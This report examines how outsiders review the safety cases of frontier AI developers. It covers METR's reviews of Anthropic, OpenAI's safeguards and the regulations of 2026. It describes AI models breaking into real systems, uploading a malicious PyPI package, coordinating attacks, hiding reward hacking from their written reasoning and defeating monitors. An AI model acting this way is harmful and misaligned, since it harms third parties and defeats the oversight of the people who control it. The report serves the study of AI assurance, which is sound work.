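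METR concluded in May that the evidence in the report was inadequate. METR (2026) adds that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, and because months of public use had produced no credible claim that the model had automated a field of research. This is a reasonable way to judge the risk, since many users would have noticed and publicised such an ability. But a reader who sees only the word "agree" will not realise that METR accepted the conclusion without accepting the safety argument.

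### What METR's reviews changed

METR's objections led Anthropic to revise its reports. An earlier version of the pilot review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, including some new ones. In March, Anthropic's revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. In May, METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one because it expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey.

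METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 report and the updated review, and recommended that people read the original. This resembles the British nuclear regulator's rule of rating a document as first submitted. If METR had published only the updated review, outsiders would have seen just the corrected argument and might have overestimated how well Anthropic had checked its own work.

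Some of METR's objections have persisted. In both October 2025 and March 2026, it wrote that Anthropic's tests of a model's goals might be misleading if the model could tell it was being tested. In March it asked for a more rigorous way of ruling out dangerous abilities than a survey of 16 people. It also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of one coding tool from 10% to nearly all of the tool's use.

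In March, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. That made the model look slightly less dangerous, but METR became slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught. Nuclear inspectors draw the same inference when they examine one narrow area in depth and find a mistake.

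### Money, vetoes and redactions

METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under what it calls an unpaid agreement. Its October 2025 and March 2026 reviews describe access and editing rights in detail but do not mention payment. Even when it is unpaid, METR depends on Anthropic to keep sharing the documents it needs for this work.

Anthropic could veto publication of the reviews in March and May. It could still veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of its August 2026 report. It did not veto any of the three, though in March METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models. Even an unused veto may affect what a reviewer writes, and METR has said that it wants to limit companies to redacting sensitive information.

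The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was light and relied only on the company's internal report. Two weeks later METR published a far deeper assessment, for which it had access to extensive private data. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Companies use such thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions, so the review of the argument became a policy check.

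The extra access meant that the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

A disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows why private access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Both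 statements were accurate, but they leave quite different impressions, and people who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR has also done its own assessment, without starting from a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and all four companies took part.

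Anthropic has other possible reviewers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, may request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when he wrote. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its misalignment section by Claude, the company's own model. Claude may catch errors in the reasoning, but its approval should carry little weight because Anthropic trained it and it belongs to the family of models under assessment.

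### OpenAI's safety cases and their reviewers

OpenAI decides on safeguards internally. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

The committee has used its power at least twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay. He added that it had often asked for more information before a final review. These requests are better evidence of independence than an organisation chart, but outsiders cannot tell how many models the committee should have delayed.

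In August 2026 OpenAI changed its safety controls after its models became able to hack computer systems on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for such systems. In September OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases during training. They cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of model misbehavior.

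OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to predict. A document OpenAI calls a safety case may therefore fall short of what a railway or nuclear assessor would expect.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's safety arrangements in stages. During research, the company keeps a model in an isolated environment. It requires a review before staff use the model for their work, and another before public release. The later stages add tests of the model's behaviour, close monitoring and protection against misuse. The stages resemble those of nuclear licensing, except that the company itself decides whether to proceed.

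Outsiders have begun to take part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and talk to its employees. The protocols for this work also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between jobs, and publication.

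These subjects supply much of the evidence for a safety case, but evaluating them one by one does not test whether the whole argument holds. METR now assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can compare them. This overlap also shows how few organisations can do the work, a shortage the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

### What the rules require in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Role for outsiders |
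|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments by developers | Companies hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Independent evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers disclose how they use outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosure, with no compulsory audit |

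Under the accord, which Reuters covered in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for the auditors. If the auditors work from those standards, they will mostly check whether each company has the right procedures and follows them, but a safety argument could pass through all of those procedures and still be wrong.

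The European code comes closest to requiring a safety case. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, which DeepMind's safety case did not do. The AI Office can read the argument, but the company does not have to wait for its approval.

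The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but their job is to test the model. A company may do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter while there are so few qualified evaluators.

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe their approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require them to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore get into legal trouble for breaking its own framework, but may not for following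 a weak one. New York's law takes a similar approach.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally. The concern with internal models is that one might get around human oversight.

### Assurance levels

Outside reviews vary widely in depth, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a review deserves. Like safety integrity levels, they are numbered 1 to 4, but they rate the audit rather than the system.

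| Level | What the auditor can judge | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | A baseline for all frontier AI now |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | More of the company's systems and decisions, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
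| 4 | All of this, with enough access to rule out any deception that matters | Not yet feasible |

Level 1 was the industry's best practice in January 2026. METR's pilot review probably belongs there, because METR relied on Anthropic's answers to the checklist and could verify few of them. METR's deeper assessment in November looks closer to level 2. The review of DeepMind's safety case does not fit the scale well, since the reviewers had almost no private information but examined the argument more systematically than many people with better access would. The levels measure how far an auditor can trust the facts, but a reviewer also needs to judge whether the conclusion follows from them.

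The proposal would make auditors more independent. It calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, full disclosure of financial ties, and new ways of paying for audits. It also recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Its many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would have more work if companies adopted the plan, so the case for more auditing should be examined carefully, though few other people have done enough auditing to know what goes wrong.

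Under the proposal, an audit's findings would lapse automatically once an important assumption behind them stopped being true. AI developers change their models so often that this could happen within weeks. METR's November review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR had already tested a newer one by the time the review came out.

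## Which assessment practices work for frontier AI

Most of the ways assessors review safety arguments in rail, nuclear power and aviation could work for frontier AI now, because they depend mainly on the assessor's habits and access. But frontier AI has much less of the engineering knowledge that those assessors take for granted. Two cases from 2026 test both points.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

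Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden data. In the tests that led to the break-ins it disclosed in July and September 2026, the prompt described the model's environment as a simulation with no internet access. The model actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its test partner, Irregular, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

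In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. The model had first written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then reasoned that the internet must be simulated, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026.

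In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the session open, and the model then broke into a real system.

In July Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and given it clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

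An assessor should have asked who had checked that the test machines could not reach the internet, and when and how they had done it. An engineer could have checked by trying to open a public web page from one of the machines. The assessor should also have asked what would protect outsiders if the check was wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

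Anthropic now wants its partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. It also wants prompts to contain an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a statement that the model has no access. The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

Isolating the machines would have protected the victims, but it would not have corrected the model's behaviour. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

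### Google's training run

Models sometimes learn to earn a reward by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers look for this partly by reading the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures.

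| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Talk of hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose there were 100 hacks in a given number of tasks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. A safety case that tracked only mentions of hacking would have shown a large improvement, even though unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled.

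This was a small run that was not part of a released model. In a comparable run without visible reasoning during training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation.

The assessor should have asked whether training had rewarded or penalised anything in the reasoning, and requested a count of shortcuts made using only the finished work. The count matters more, because a developer may not know whether its training did this. Anthropic, for example, found in spring 2026 that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought.

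### The practices one by one

**Writing expectations before reading** requires an assessor who can imagine how the system might cause harm. Assessors of frontier AI can partly do this by using published incidents and developers' own lists of dangers. For example, Anthropic (2025) considers the danger that a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. But an assessor who starts from the company's list may miss the same dangers as the company. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Assessors would have a better starting point if they shared a public list of hazards and updated it after each incident.

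**Deep sampling** needs access to the original records. AI developers can supply unusually good ones, because they can store every action a model takes and the reasoning it writes, but assessors have had difficulty getting to see them. Jurkovic and colleagues did their light review under terms that predated Anthropic's promise of wider access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). Such access would have to become a standard condition of review so that assessors could trace claims to their evidence without depending on a developer's goodwill.

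AI developers could start **closing findings only on evidence** now. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the flags, which left those environments in use for longer. This is much like the assessor on the Cambrian lines accepting a substitute for the missing report. To remedy this, developers could require whoever closes a finding to record the evidence, and have someone outside the team check a sample.

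**Tying evidence to a baseline** is technically easy because a developer can identify the exact file that contains a model, but developers don't always test that file. xAI (2025) ran all its evaluations of Grok 4 Fast on a "near-final release checkpoint", a version saved shortly before the one it released. The difference may be harmless, but someone has to show this, because results can change between versions. When Anthropic recreated its cybersecurity incidents in a simulation, Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs and its successor, Opus 4.8, did so in 39%. Developers would need to repeat the decisive tests on the version they intend to use, with the tools, instructions and monitoring it will have in use.

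**Staged permission** works only if someone can still refuse before the danger exists. A reactor cannot melt down before it is fuelled, but a model can break into a real company while its developer is still testing it, so the first permission has to come before the dangerous tests. Developers sometimes stop or undo work themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and required each repaired one to pass a new review. In February it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. But no outside body has the power to hold a project at each stage.

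**Diverse protections** have to fail for different reasons. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, itself based on a Claude model, would have caught the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the attacking model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This was a common-cause failure, since the same faulty reasoning defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor meant to back it up.

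Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would create a different weakness. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it caused. Developers could use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, plus a network block that doesn't involve an AI model.

Investigating near misses may be the assessment practice best suited to AI, because investigators can rerun an incident many times, or with one detail changed, to find out whether a good outcome was luck. Rail investigators cannot do this with a collision. One Anthropic research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and in July the company took this as an encouraging sign. When researchers reran the episode, the model usually carried on attacking.

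Companies already learn from one another's incidents. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later examined that case and describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. But reporting is still largely up to the companies. After outsiders found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, OpenAI admitted that the field has no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour (quoted in Muncaster). Regulators would have to define what counts as a near miss and make reporting compulsory.

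### What the older industries have that AI lacks

A nuclear inspector usually judges a submission against relevant good practice, but AI developers are still working out what good practice is in their field. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three versions of the company's safety framework between May 2024 and September 2025. Frequent revision is sensible when people are learning quickly, but it leaves little time to see whether a practice fails. An AI assessor therefore has to ask why a practice should work, whereas a nuclear inspector can often check that the operator followed it.

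The older industries also have theories of how their systems fail. An engineer can calculate roughly how large a crack a steel vessel will tolerate, but nobody can do a similar calculation for a model's tendency to explain away evidence. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for that tendency, and found that it had been declining in newer models before anyone was tracking it closely.

There is an early theory of how training affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments in which a model could cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did. An assessor has good reason to ask how many training environments allowed cheating, much as an inspector asks about welds, though no one can yet calculate a failure rate from the answer.

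A general-purpose model also lacks a defined setting of use. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and test computer security. A developer can define the setting more narrowly for internal work, but that definition has to include everything the company does. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of internal coding agents before the incidents, but later acknowledged that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

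The design doesn't stay still for long either, which leaves the assessor little time.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor design | 5 years |
| Britain's target for assessing future reactor designs | 2 years |
| From the Hong Kong signalling assessor's October 2018 warning to the crash | 5 months, with the concerns unresolved |
| From Google's Gemini 3 Pro safety report to its Gemini 4 Argon report | 11 months |
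| Average gap between Anthropic's Opus models from 4.6 to 5, in 2026 | About 2 months |

Signalling assessments have no standard length because the assessor works alongside the project. But in frontier AI, a disagreement as long as the one in Hong Kong could continue until after two Opus models had been replaced by newer ones.

Full-time reviewers would solve part of the problem. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case part-time might have finished in three weeks if they had worked on nothing else, but some evidence comes only from months of use, and they could not have gathered it any faster.

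Developers could also borrow the railways' division between generic and specific safety cases. One case could cover the monitoring system and state the conditions under which it works. Each new model would then need a shorter case showing that it meets those conditions. Reuse has risks, as on the Cambrian lines. The next model may more easily mislead a monitor that worked on the last one.

### An invented example

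Suppose a developer wants 400 of its engineers to use a new model as a coding agent. In its safety case, the developer claims that the model will not evade the company's monitoring. The model did not try to evade it in 2,000 test tasks, and a second model reads the first model's reasoning and actions and blocks anything suspicious.

Having read only the claim, the assessor writes down what a good case should contain:

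- the exact version of the model, with its tools and permissions
- every place where the model will run
- tests with impossible tasks or unclear permissions, which featured in the Anthropic incidents
- trials in which engineers plant attempts to get past the monitor
- the results that would make the company withdraw the model.

The assessor then reads the case and records three findings.

| Finding | A reply to reject | A reply that closes the finding |
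|---|---|---|
| The tests used a version from three weeks before the end of training | The later changes were minor | The team repeats the tests on the final version |
| The model's reasoning might persuade the monitor to allow an attack | The monitor works well on ordinary tasks | The monitor catches all of 300 planted attempts with misleading reasoning, and a fixed rule stops the model from changing the monitoring software |
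| The case leaves out the machines that run overnight tests | Those machines hold no sensitive data | An engineer demonstrates that the monitor covers those machines too |

Even if the developer gives all three acceptable replies, the evidence doesn't justify the claim. By the rule of three, 2,000 tasks without an attempt are consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 667. At that rate, if each engineer gives the model 50 tasks a day, there could be 30 attempts a day. A monitor that caught 300 out of 300 could still miss 1%, so an attempt might get past it about every three days.

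The assessor should reject the claim as written and recommend a trial with 20 engineers for 20 working days. At the same rates, an attempt would get past the monitor at most about once in 67 working days. If nobody found an attempt in the trial's 20,000 tasks, the tests and the trial together would lower the upper bound to about 1 in 7,300 tasks. Someone would also have to read a sample of the transcripts, because the monitor can't count the attempts it misses.

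Even then, with all 400 engineers using the model, an attempt could get past the monitor about every 37 working days. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do after getting past the monitor, so the developer would have to add an analysis of this to the safety case before expanding use. The permission should lapse if the developer changes the model, its tools or the monitor. All these figures assume that the tests and planted attempts resemble real work, and the assessor should keep questioning that assumption.

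### The dispute over whether safety engineering transfers

Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, think the principles of safety engineering apply to AI, but they don't think anyone can understand a large model well enough to trust it with a critical function on its own. They would put simpler, conventionally engineered protections around it. That suits a coding agent, because an ordinary program can block its network access. The approach is harder to apply to a model that gives advice, because a simple program can't tell whether the advice is dangerous.

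Feakins and colleagues also think the methods transfer, and complain that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" while leaving out much of the practice. Developers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but this fails if they drop the techniques those industries use. Feakins and colleagues think the main omission is work throughout the system's life. Many AI safety cases cover only whether a finished model is safe to release, and their evidence is that testers found nothing wrong with it. Safety cases should also cover the choice of training data, the training and monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues accept that some methods may not transfer, including many numerical ones and the mathematical proof of software.

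Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object instead that a developer could produce one compelling safety case and then stop testing. They base this interpretation on a 1997 British military standard.

Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence throughout development, and that the British military keeps reassessing its systems until they leave service. They are right about the intention, but the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to be kept up to date, and safety cases do go wrong in the way the critics describe.

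Feakins and colleagues' example argument for a frontier model gives some support to both sides. It sets out controls during development, at release and afterwards, so a reader can see where evidence is missing. But many of its results are placeholders, such as an "X%" increase in how faithfully a model's reasoning reflects what it does. Google's training run suggests that a developer could easily fill such a gap with a misleading number.

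Greenblatt's objection is therefore strongest where a company can release a model only if it concludes that the model is safe, because the company then has a reason to accept weak figures. The objection is much weaker if the company may report that it has not shown the model to be safe, and must then restrict the model's use until it can.
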